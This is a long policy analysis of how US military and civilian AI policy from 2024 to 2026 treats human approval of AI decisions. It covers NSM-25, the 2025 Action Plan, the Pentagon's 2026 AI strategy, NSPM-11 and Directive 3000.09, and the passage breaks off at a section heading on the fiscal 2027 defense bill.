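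The Army tried again in the late 1990s with the Future Combat System, a network of crewed and uncrewed vehicles that would let soldiers "see first, understand first, act first". In 2012 the research organization RAND judged the program largely a failure, partly because its timetable was too aggressive. Its software also had trouble combining data automatically into a shared picture of the battlefield. In 2022 the JADC2 planners made a similar promise to "sense", "make sense" and "act".

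Reynolds accepts that AI and its training data have advanced since those programs. Their failures are good reason to doubt a delivery date, but they don't show that a working system would bring no advantage. His other objection would apply even to a working system. Militaries have repeatedly hoped that faster action in battle would lead to short wars, and he cites scholars who warn that it often doesn't. An enemy skilled at deception could also feed a fast system false signals, leading commanders to make the wrong decision sooner. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) similarly warns that Western forces are again relying on technology while neglecting the human side of war.

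### Faster escalation

Some of the people who want faster systems also warn that speed could turn a crisis into a war. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons Increases Risks* notes that the NSCAI commissioners attributed part of the risk of unintended escalation to faster warfare, which leaves less time and space to calm a conflict down. Security Management's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation* reports that in earlier RAND wargames, the speed of AI-guided unmanned systems occasionally led to unintended escalation. RAND's researchers also worried that each side would have strong incentives to use autonomous systems early. Games with imagined forces can show how such a crisis might unfold, but not how often it would happen.

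The risk of escalation complicates the argument about an unchecked opponent. If both sides remove human approval, their advantages over each other may cancel out, while both lose the time in which a person could notice a false alarm. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* describes a similar dilemma and proposes that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to allow only humans to authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Nobody could verify the pledges, but a country with some confidence in its rivals' restraint would have less reason to build a risky system.

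Hill and Gerras also start from the fear of falling behind but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They expect rivals to build lethal AI whatever the United States does, so they want the country to lead in building it and then negotiate controls from a position of strength. The two proposals differ partly because the commissioners' pledge covered only nuclear weapons. For other weapons, the commissioners rejected a global ban and favored shared standards. The underlying disagreement is whether a promise of restraint can influence a rival when no one can check it.

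### What people do when they can't keep up

A military may keep human approval and still lose its benefits. In the second part of their series, Hill and Gerras compare future officers to two women in an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy* who wrap chocolates on an accelerating conveyor belt. When they fall behind, they hide the unwrapped chocolates in their mouths, clothes and hats. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt sped up.

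Hill and Gerras expect officers in machine-speed systems to cope in three main ways. They may bundle decisions, such as by approving one plan with forty strikes, and lose track of what each strike involves. They may accept the AI's recommendations without proper scrutiny. They may also change the settings without permission, so that the screen shows less information or the software handles more cases alone. In every case, the records could still show a human in the loop. Hill and Gerras add that the parts of these systems are closely interdependent, so one officer's shortcut could cause failures elsewhere.

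Hill and Gerras's main example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Another said that a further 36,000 targets were waiting. Reviewing them would take 200 hours at 20 seconds each, or 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. These accounts show that human review can become a formality under pressure, but they come from one war, so they can't establish how often this happens. The rest of their argument is a forecast based on psychology.

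One possible lesson is to redesign the human role. Hill and Gerras go furthest, wanting the United States to develop AI that makes lethal decisions independently and to test it against human experts in realistic simulations. Annett would keep people more involved, but let authority move between human and machine as tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation change. A person would directly approve decisions that commit the country to something serious, and supervise when the machine needs to act quickly. In a third arrangement, "human-near-the-loop", people would shape the system's aims and thresholds.

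Annett's scheme is more precise than a general demand for a human in the loop, but its conditions can conflict. During a missile crisis, the fast tempo is a reason to give authority to the machine, while the risk of escalation is a reason to give it to a person. Annett doesn't say which should prevail or set thresholds for shifting authority. Someone would have to set those thresholds in advance, so shifting authority would also be a kind of preset limit.

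The other possible lesson is to slow the system down enough for people to do their job. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack, with exemptions for defenses against incoming munitions and waivers for operational need. The figure draws on studies of people taking back control from automated cars. Drivers needed at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness and gained little after about seven. Driving is an imperfect guide to choosing targets, and the group admits that five seconds might not have prevented the case it discusses most, in which a US Patriot battery shot down an allied Tornado jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

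The Lavender testimony suggests a more serious weakness in the proposed minimum delay. The officer who called himself a stamp of approval had 20 seconds per target, four times that minimum. A delay before each action does little for someone facing an endless queue of complicated cases, so a commander who wanted real review would also have to limit how many targets the system proposed. The Cipher Brief article accepts two honest responses to empty review. One is to slow or narrow the system. The other is to admit that it is effectively autonomous and hold the people who built, tested and authorized it more responsible for what it does.

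Hill and Gerras reject slowing down because they expect an enemy to set the pace. But a benefits office with too many claims could produce the same bundled approvals and altered settings, even though it faces no enemy.

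## What the 2024 memorandum and the 2025 Action Plan say

The spillover argument assumes that national AI policy has adopted two military claims: that the side that decides faster wins, and that approving each action slows a side down. Neither claim appears in the public text of the 2024 national security memorandum or the 2025 AI Action Plan. Both documents mainly urge Americans to adopt AI quickly and stay ahead of rivals, which is different from making decisions faster. They differ much more on human control. The Biden administration paired its memorandum with detailed oversight duties, while the Trump administration's plan contains almost nothing about who should approve what an AI system does.

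### What a word search finds

The table shows how often key terms appear in the Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, and in the Trump White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

| Term | NSM-25 | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| "machine speed" | 0 | 0 |
| "decision advantage" | 0 | 0 |
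| "speed" | 3 | 2 |
| "dominance" | 0 | 8 |
| "human" | 31 | 2 |
| "oversight" | 6 | 0 |

In NSM-25, President Biden asked for "responsible speed" in putting AI to use for national security and in making American AI safe and trustworthy. He warned that without it the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". The memorandum's public text does not call for decision advantage or for action at machine speed.

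This correction can't extend to the classified annex, which may contain arguments about decision speed that outsiders can't check. The public text describes the annex only as covering further sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

The 31 matches for "human" exaggerate how much NSM-25 has to do with human control. Twenty-two come from the phrase "human rights", one from "humanitarian" and one from the name of the health department. Of the remaining seven, three concern a person's authority over an AI system:

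- Armed forces must use AI in operations "within a responsible human chain of command and control".
- Operators who don't understand a system may be unable to exercise appropriate judgment.
- Agencies must set requirements for human training, assessment and oversight when they use high-impact AI.

A chain of command makes someone accountable for what a system does, but that person does not have to approve each action. The think tank CSIS reports in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* that one official explained the policy to it in similar terms. The official said commanders are accountable for what their organizations do, whether or not AI plays an important part.

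The Action Plan uses "dominance" eight times, twice in the name of the National Energy Dominance Council and six times to describe American leadership in AI or in technology generally. "Human" appears once in "human flourishing" and once in the name of a council of federal personnel officers. A plan could require a person's approval without using the words "human" or "oversight", so the passages matter more than the counts.

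### Which kinds of speed the documents ask for

Sorting the passages on speed by what is supposed to happen faster gives this result:

| What should or might go faster | NSM-25 | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of AI | Hiring, buying and certifying systems for national security agencies | Use of AI by industry, federal staff and the armed forces |
| Decisions made with AI's help | None | Manual office processes and environmental reviews |
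| Action too fast for a person to review | None | None |
| Threats that use AI | Cyberattacks and the development of biological or chemical weapons | None |
| Research, construction and other support | Visas, building permits, model testing and safety research | Permits, power supply, scientific research and retraining |
| AI progress and its effects | Rules must keep up with the technology | Workers must adapt to changes in the labor market |

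NSM-25 called on agencies to speed up the "responsible approval of AI systems" for national security use. Approval here means certifying a system before anyone uses it, not authorizing each action it takes. Faster certification could leave less time for testing, although the memorandum also instructed officials revising purchasing rules to keep "appropriate checks" on safety.

In the 2024 memorandum, the passage closest to the military idea of machine speed is about attackers. President Biden told the National Security Agency to build tests of whether misused AI models could speed up offensive cyber operations. He did not argue that defenders should give up human approval to keep pace.

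The administration's public case for NSM-25 was also about adoption. On the day of the memorandum's release, Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, said in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024) that the United States had to deploy AI in its national security agencies faster than its rivals did in theirs. He warned that a country with the best models could still lose, as a team can if it leaves its best players off the field.

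Sullivan argued that safeguards would speed up adoption, because people who doubt a system's reliability are slower to use it. His example was the early railroads, where safety standards let trains run faster. CSIS adds that officials who know exactly what the rules forbid will worry less about breaking one by accident. Both points are plausible for testing and clear rules, which an agency can settle before a system goes into use. They don't apply to prior approval, because stopping repeatedly for permission slows a system while it is in use.

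The Action Plan's passages on faster decisions concern civilian work. The Trump White House wanted federal offices to use AI for "accelerating slow and often manual internal processes". It also wanted more agencies to join PermitAI, an Energy Department project that applies AI to environmental reviews. This second proposal is connected to the race with other countries, because the plan says America's permitting rules make it almost impossible to build data centers and power plants as fast as AI dominance requires.

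Here international rivalry is a reason for a civilian office to decide faster. This differs from Boyd's argument, because no opponent is trying to act before the reviewer can decide. The rivalry could still put pressure on human review if officials came to see time spent reading as a loss to China. The plan calls for better reviews as well as faster ones, and doesn't say whether an official must check the AI's work before signing.

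### The 2024 Framework: bans and the nuclear provision

Most of the Biden administration's rules on human control were in a companion document released the same day, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which applied to AI used as part of a national security system. Neither document is still in force, because NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", a phrase that covers the Framework although the White House did not name it.

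Under the Framework, agencies could not use AI for nine purposes. Several of these bans protected civil rights. For example, an agency could not track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. Four others affected what a person had to do:

- **Nuclear weapons.** Agencies could not remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.
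- **Civilian casualties.** Before a strike, they could not use AI to estimate casualties and collateral damage unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates.
- **Immigration.** AI could not make the final determination of a person's immigration classification, including asylum, or of their entry into the country.
- **Intelligence reports.** Agencies could not circulate a report based solely on AI output without a sufficient warning to readers.

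The immigration ban came closest to requiring prior approval of each decision, because software could recommend refusing an asylum seeker but a person had to decide. The casualty rule required "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from the staff responsible, but didn't specify how much time or information they needed. Agencies could meet the rule on intelligence reports by adding a label, without anyone approving the contents.

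The nuclear provision covered the information that reaches a president as well as the order the president sends, so an agency could not defend a fully automated warning system just by pointing out that the president still gave the order. But the provision applied only to "critical" actions, a word the Framework did not define. It also did not explain what being "in the loop" required, so giving an officer ten seconds to confirm a warning might have been enough. Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* described the provision as a reaffirmation of longstanding American policy.

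The Framework left autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, so the nuclear provision was its only explicit requirement for a human in the loop. Governments already broadly agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

### High-impact uses, oversight duties and waivers

Agencies could use AI for many other sensitive purposes if they took precautions. The Framework defined high-impact uses much as the civilian rules do, but it also counted risks to national security and international norms. It presumed that a use was high-impact if AI controlled or significantly influenced any activity on a list. The list included:

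- identifying or tracking people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action
- classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or insider threat, if this could affect their liberty, job or immigration status
- deploying malicious software that could rewrite itself or spread without human oversight
- producing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone

An agency with a high-impact system had to weigh its benefits against its risks, test it in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone independent of its developers evaluate it. If the benefits didn't meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. Operators needed training in how the system could fail. The agency also had to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

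Agencies' main duty was to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight of AI-based decisions or actions". They had to make particular people accountable and provide a way to refer difficult cases to senior leaders. The quoted wording allowed a person to approve actions in advance, supervise them with the power to veto, or set limits beforehand. For example, if an intelligence agency's software flagged 40 employees a week as possible insider threats, the agency might have had an investigator examine each case before acting, or it might have argued that a supervisor who watched the overall pattern provided appropriate oversight. The agency had considerable discretion but had to explain its choice in a risk assessment.

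The rules were somewhat more specific for AI that affected federal employees and people with job offers. Agencies had to tell them when AI had informed an adverse decision, such as denying them access to classified information. Where practicable, agencies also had to have a person consider any appeal.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer had to conclude in writing that following a practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, threaten exceptionally grave damage to national security, or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A chief AI officer could have argued that waiting for human review was such an impediment.

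When granting a waiver, the officer had to consult civil liberties officials or other relevant officials, could not delegate the decision, and had to report it to the president's national security adviser within three days. Departments had to publish the number of waivers each year. Waivers could cover only the minimum practices for high-impact AI, not the nuclear provision or the other bans.

NSM-25 and the Framework also show that civilian rules influenced national security rules. President Biden ordered the Framework as a counterpart to the OMB memorandum that then governed AI in other federal agencies, and wanted the two to be as consistent as possible. The Framework incorporates that memorandum's list of sensitive activities into its definition of high-impact AI. Similar rules in the two fields are therefore weak evidence that military practice shaped the civilian ones.

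### The Action Plan's defense section

The Action Plan covers the Department of Defense mainly in one short section, although other parts assign it work. The administration wanted the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI to preserve America's military preeminence, while keeping their use of it secure and reliable. Four of the section's five recommendations concern skills, a virtual proving ground, access to computing power in an emergency, and teaching at military colleges.

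The remaining recommendation is that the department should sort and evaluate the workflows in its main operational and supporting functions, then list those it most wants to automate. Once it has successfully automated a workflow, it should "strive to permanently transition" to the AI version "as quickly as practicable".

"Quickly" describes the changeover, so the plan calls for fast adoption. It doesn't require the workflow itself to run faster or mention removing people from it. An office that pays contractors' invoices, for example, might have AI match each invoice to its contract and a clerk approve the payment, or it might let AI pay anything below $5,000. The department could call either version successful, because the plan doesn't define success or specify who should judge it.

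For human authorization, the word "permanently" matters more than "quickly". A permanent transition could preserve the clerk's approval if the trial kept it, but if the trial dropped it, restoring it later might be difficult, especially once the clerks had moved to other jobs and the office had lost its manual procedure. A contractor might then change its invoice format and cause errors that had not occurred in the trial. The plan doesn't recommend a fallback to people or a date for reviewing the decision, though the words "strive" and "practicable" leave the department room to provide both.

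The recommendation covers "operational" functions as well as office work, so it could apply to the analysis that supports a strike. It did not change Directive 3000.09, whose requirements for human judgment continued to apply to weapons. However, an AI system that ranks targets for a staff officer may not meet the directive's definition of a weapon system, and the plan does not add a human judgment requirement for such systems.

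### "Try-first" and the civilian sections

The White House proposed a "try-first" culture and blamed large organizations' slow adoption of AI on distrust, poor understanding of the technology, complicated regulation and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". The last reason resembles Sullivan's argument. By that reasoning, better rules about responsibility could help a hospital adopt AI sooner, and those rules might include a doctor's approval.

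The Action Plan's main remedies are national standards, measurements of how much AI raises productivity, and regulatory sandboxes. A sandbox lets companies test products with a regulator's cooperation, usually with some rules relaxed. Under the plan, companies in sandboxes would deploy AI tools rapidly and share their data and results openly. The plan does not identify which rules regulators should relax. An insurer could take part and still require a nurse to approve each claim refusal by its AI agent, and the shared results could show how many wrong refusals the nurse caught.

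The plan's deregulatory proposals are more likely to affect human approval than the phrase "try-first". Under the plan, OMB would work with agencies to revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" the development or deployment of AI. The administration also wanted to withhold AI-related federal funding from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, while respecting their right to pass "prudent" laws. A state law requiring a nurse to approve every refusal of a claim could fall into either category. Companies would have an incentive to call the requirement a hindrance, and the plan includes no test for whether a hindrance is necessary.

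The 2025 Action Plan's proposals to remove AI rules do more than encourage adoption, because removing a rule can change what a company must do. But they concern AI regulation in general and don't single out human review.

In the plan's section on civilian government, the administration praised OMB for "reducing onerous rules" left by President Biden. One of the documents it cited, M-25-21, still requires human oversight of high-impact AI, so federal agencies had oversight duties even though the plan didn't mention them. The administration also recommended giving AI tools and training to all federal employees whose work could benefit from them. An employee who drafts a letter with such a tool and reads it before sending it still authorizes the letter. If the agency later replaces the tool with an agent that sends letters by itself, the plan doesn't say whether someone must read them.

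Defense appears directly in the 2025 Action Plan's civilian material once, among the measures for encouraging industry to adopt AI. The plan recommends that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies regularly compare how far national security bodies in the United States and in competitor and adversary countries have adopted AI tools, and adjust their own adoption programs accordingly. This comparison could push defense agencies to use more AI, but it does not cover hospitals or insurers, or measure how much human approval remains.

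### Research on interpretability and control

The administration's most direct admission of AI's limits also appears in the civilian part of the plan. Developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, the plan concedes, and this makes advanced AI hard to predict and hard to use where lives are at stake. The White House proposed a research program on three problems:

- interpretability, meaning the study of how a model arrives at its outputs
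- "AI control systems", a term it did not define
- robustness against people who try to make a system fail

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would lead the program, with help from the Commerce Department's center for AI standards and the National Science Foundation. Several agencies would organize a hackathon where academic experts test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security weaknesses.

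This research could strengthen human approval by giving reviewers grounds to reject a recommendation, such as when a claims reviewer sees that an agent relied on a patient's postcode. It could also weaken approval, because an organization that can predict an agent's behavior more accurately may let it handle more cases alone. The administration's stated aim was to use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains", which suggests it wanted better understanding so that AI could be used more widely. Wider use doesn't have to mean fewer approvals, and the plan doesn't specify how much evidence would justify removing an approval step.

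The admission is also in tension with the defense section. If developers often can't explain a model's output, a successful trial is limited evidence for automating a workflow permanently. The Action Plan recommends that safety-critical systems detect changes in their own performance and raise alerts, that agencies prepare to respond when AI fails, and that the Pentagon keep refining its guidance on responsible AI. These measures would reduce the problem by helping someone notice a failure, but they wouldn't solve it, because an alert about a wrong payment may arrive after the money has gone.

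### How specialists read the documents

Breaking Defense reported that the 2024 documents required human oversight, testing and other safeguards for many military and intelligence uses of AI, but placed no significant new restrictions on autonomous weapons. The documents banned few uses outright. More often, they allowed agencies to proceed after completing an extensive checklist.

Michael Horowitz, a professor who had recently worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon, told the publication that NSM-25 balanced clear prohibitions with rapid adoption, and used the phrase "responsible speed". He knew how the department tested AI, but he was speaking as an insider who had helped to make the policies that NSM-25 built on.

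Others paid more attention to the race. The trade publication DefenseScoop presented NSM-25 as an attempt to speed up AI adoption at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies while dealing with the technology's security risks. In CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of reactions from a Georgetown University research center, the analyst Hanna Dohmen wrote that part of the motive was to stop rivals such as China from undermining American competitiveness. Officials had told reporters much the same in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), where they said they wanted both to keep the country's edge over its rivals and to build effective safeguards.

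These readings are compatible, because the Biden administration presented safeguards as a way to win the race. It is uncertain whether they would have had that effect. CSIS pointed out that agencies had long struggled to remove the obstacles to adoption that NSM-25 identified, such as slow hiring and purchasing. Many of the new duties were also not due to begin until 2025, under the next president. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet announcing NSPM-11, later said that NSM-25 had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

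The Action Plan is more explicit about the race. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a summary for Lawfare, wrote that the plan treats dominance in AI as foundational to national security and focuses on staying ahead of China. This fairly describes the plan's introduction, which opens with a race for "global dominance" and compares it to the space race. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Sorelle Friedler objected that the government's demand for "objective" AI would interfere with companies' decisions about what their models may generate. Her objection shows that an administration promising to free companies from red tape could still use its buying power to influence how they build AI.

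## The 2026 military AI strategy and the memorandum NSPM-11

In January 2026, the Pentagon's AI strategy adopted the claim that speed wins, which doesn't appear in the public text of the 2024 memorandum or the 2025 Action Plan. Five months later, President Trump replaced the 2024 memorandum with NSPM-11, which holds commanders accountable for AI but doesn't require anyone to approve the AI's actions in advance. Neither the strategy nor NSPM-11 regulates civilian agents. Where NSPM-11 connects military and civilian rules, it directs officials to borrow from the civilian ones.

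### The seven projects

The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a January 9 memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. He wanted an "AI-first" force and ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader and a first demonstration due within six months.

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Pair elite units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
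| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop AI agents that help commanders manage battles |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Improve AI-enabled simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Give leading AI models to three million civilian and military staff |
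| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | Write a playbook for developing and deploying office agents quickly and securely |

Agent Network is the project that matters most for human authorization in war. Its agents are meant to help "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". In planning, an agent might compare three ways of moving fuel and leave the choice to a staff officer. In executing a kill chain, it might match a newly detected missile launcher to the nearest aircraft and send the order. Hegseth described the project as "decision support", which suggests that a person decides, but executing a kill chain is more than giving advice. He didn't specify who must approve which step.

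Enterprise Agents is closer to civilian work. A company that follows its playbook to build an agent for the Pentagon's travel claims could follow it again when building one for an insurer, including any advice on approvals. The memorandum also leaves the question of approvals open.

### What "speed wins" means

In the memorandum, Hegseth writes that "speed wins". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a stronger version from him: "Speed wins; speed dominates." The slogan "speed defines victory in the AI era", often linked with the strategy, does not appear in the memorandum.

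He mostly meant adoption speed. He argues in the memorandum that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, so the department must treat "cycle time and adoption rates" as decisive. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and updates to arrive "faster than the enemy can adapt". Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

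One of Hegseth's measures might concern decision speed. Each project must report an "operational cycle-time", which could mean the time a unit takes to go from detecting something to acting on it, but he didn't define the term. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* also connects fast AI adoption with fast decisions. It reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael told the department to match the private AI sector's speed to keep "decision superiority on the battlefield". That connection needs an argument, because a headquarters could install every new model within a month and decide no faster if the same general still has to read the same briefing.

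Hegseth came closest to discussing the risks of caution when he wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to behave as people intend, so he may have been accepting that some systems will misbehave. He may instead have meant incomplete agreement between offices. On either reading, the sentence is a reason to shorten the checks before a system enters service. It doesn't address whether a person should approve what the system does afterward.

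### The barriers Hegseth wanted removed

Hegseth listed the "blockers" he wanted gone:

- restrictions on sharing data
- authorizations to operate, the security clearances that government software needs before anyone can run it
- test and evaluation, and certification
- slow contracting and hiring
- other policies that hold back rapid experimentation and fielding

Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war". The under secretary for research and engineering sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute.

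The list does not include human approval. The memorandum contains no rule on human judgment over the use of force, and the word "human" occurs only in the phrase "human flourishing". Hegseth used the heading "responsible AI" to address ideological bias in models and vendors' limits on lawful military uses. There is also a classified annex, which could contain more.

This silence left existing rules in force, but the board could weaken them. The Pentagon requires human judgment over autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, which is department policy, not a statute. The directive has its own waiver procedure, and Hegseth didn't say whether the board could bypass it. The official who sets up the board is also one of the three who must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development.

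An indirect effect is more likely. If the board cuts testing, operators will know less about how a system fails, so their approval will be a weaker safeguard even if every procedure still requires it.

### The four pillars of NSPM-11

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. Its policy has four pillars. "Adoption" means removing unnecessary barriers and giving national security staff the most advanced models "without delay". "Adaptation" means using commercial and open-source AI where it suits the mission, and customizing it or building something else where it doesn't. Under "assurance", agencies must test their systems, keep them reliable and controllable, and make sure no vendor can switch them off or alter them without the government's approval. "Accountability" bars agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and holds commanders and agency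 heads responsible for those obligations.

In the memorandum, speed again means the speed of AI adoption. The terms "decision advantage" and "machine speed" do not appear. The word "human" appears once, in a complaint that competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". This implies that American agencies should do better, but the memorandum neither defines human oversight nor sets a general rule requiring it.

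The nearest substitute for human approval is controllability. The White House defines a system as controllable if people can monitor its operation and its results, and "take corrective action as needed". Suppose an intelligence agency lets an AI agent suspend the building access of employees it flags as security risks. One night the agent locks out 30 people. The next morning a security officer reads the log, finds five mistakes and restores those employees' access. The system meets the definition because the agency monitored and corrected the outcomes, even though no one approved any of the suspensions.

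The definition sets no deadline for the correction. A correction the next morning may be good enough for a lockout, but a commander who learns that a strike hit the wrong building can only prevent the next mistake. Directive 3000.09 is stricter about timing for one class of weapon. Operators of a supervised autonomous weapon must be able to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

NSPM-11 also requires systems to be steerable, meaning that people can shape a system's internal behavior toward chosen objectives. Steering happens mostly before the system acts, and correction can happen after. An agency may add a person's approval in between, but the memorandum doesn't require this.

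The emphasis on chain of command works the same way. The White House defined the chain as the line of properly designated people who exercise authority and control to reach a lawful objective. A general in that line answers for what a platoon does without having approved each shot, and can answer for an AI system on the same terms. Biden administration officials took a similar view of command in 2024 but added specific bans and duties. A cautious commander may still demand prior approval to avoid being blamed for a mistake. Accountability gives less protection when a system works too fast for the accountable person to have a real chance to step in.

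### Borrowing from civilian rules

Section 3(c) of NSPM-11 gives the director of OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to replace the 2024 rules on AI in national security systems. They should "maximize consistency" with the rules for other federal systems, "to the extent appropriate". The White House named M-25-21, which requires human oversight of high-impact AI, as an example of those rules.

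On paper, civilian rules influence defense rules, as they did under President Biden, which is the reverse of what the spillover argument predicts. Officials could also make the two sets of rules consistent by loosening the civilian ones, but section 3(c) does not instruct them to.

How much the clause protects human oversight depends on the word "appropriate". The new policy must also fit the four pillars, the first of which is faster adoption. For the agent that suspends building access, the drafters could copy the civilian duty of human oversight in full or decide that security work needs a looser version. The policy was due by September 3, 2026, and it is unclear whether officials have issued it.

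### Supporters and critics of the memorandum

In its *Fact Sheet*, the White House argued that the 2024 memorandum had left troops dependent on single vendors, and that the new one would give them the best AI while ensuring responsible use. Rocco, speaking for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the updated policies and the push for technical staff. The group supports faster adoption of AI but has also proposed a minimum delay before most lethal actions.

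The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected to the memorandum four days after the signing. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that it "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting cautious governance first to putting "speed of adoption first".

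The critics have the better case so far on human authorization. The 2024 Framework barred AI from making the final decision on an asylum claim within national security systems, and an inspector could check whether an agency had obeyed. An inspector can check much less under a general duty to keep systems controllable and commanders accountable. Supporters can reply that the policy due under section 3(c) might restore specific rules, but that reply is sound only if the policy does so.

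### What Directive 3000.09 requires

NSPM-11 also ordered a new version of the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon office responsible for the rule, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

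The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". They can exercise that judgment when they choose a weapon, set its limits or launch it, as well as when they approve a target. Suppose a commander checks that a ten-kilometer square contains no civilian radars, then sends a drone to destroy air-defense radars there over the next 40 minutes. The drone picks its own targets. Under the directive it is an autonomous weapon, because "radars in this square" is a class of targets and not a specific group that an operator selected. The commander has used judgment, but nobody has approved the attack on any particular radar.

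Several rules are meant to ensure that people actually exercise this judgment. Controls must show operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The weapon must report its status clearly, and trained operators must have a clear way to switch its functions on and off. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

Senior officials review each weapon, not each use of it. Before formal development, three officials verify that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before the weapon enters service, three officials verify that tests have demonstrated both, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous ones and those that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against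 equipment, but the requirement of human judgment still applies.

A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets or setting take it outside what the officials approved. This could conflict with Hegseth's wish to have new models within 30 days of release. If a weapon relied on a commercial model that the department replaced every month, someone would have to decide each month whether the weapon had changed enough to need another review. A board with orders to remove barriers might prefer to decide that no review was needed.

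Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not use the phrase "in the loop", and it allows for weapons that need no human input after activation. The official's statement is true only if activating the weapon counts as being in the loop. By that definition, an AI agent that handles refunds for a retailer would have a human in the loop because a manager switched it on.

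### The overdue update

The update was due by September 3, 2026. Just Security described it as pending in late July, and there was no sign of a new public version by early December. The department may have issued one without publishing it, so any changes are unknown.

Before the deadline, specialists disagreed about what the update should do. Crowell & Moring warned clients that it could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare, while Just Security favored tighter definitions over an overhaul. Horowitz told NOTUS he was not especially concerned, because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. The military's interest in reliability is a safeguard against weapons that malfunction, but it does less to preserve human judgment over weapons that work well.

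In a June letter to the Pentagon, Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyze the risk to American troops, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, because American forces could then lose access to foreign bases or airspace. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) adds that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the existing directive. Even a published update might not show outsiders how much human judgment operators exercise in practice.

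CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the current definitions miss much of what matters. Software can now combine sensor feeds, select targets and decide when to strike, so CSIS wants the department to treat that software as a weapon system in its own right. If the department agreed, the tools Agent Network develops for kill chains could need senior review.

The war with Iran shows why the definition matters. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Several teams may have reviewed targets in parallel, so the average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each. American forces also mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war, reportedly because outdated data labeled it a military facility. The reports don't establish that AI caused the error, but they suggest a limit to human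 approval, since a person who checks a target against the same outdated data will probably approve it.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

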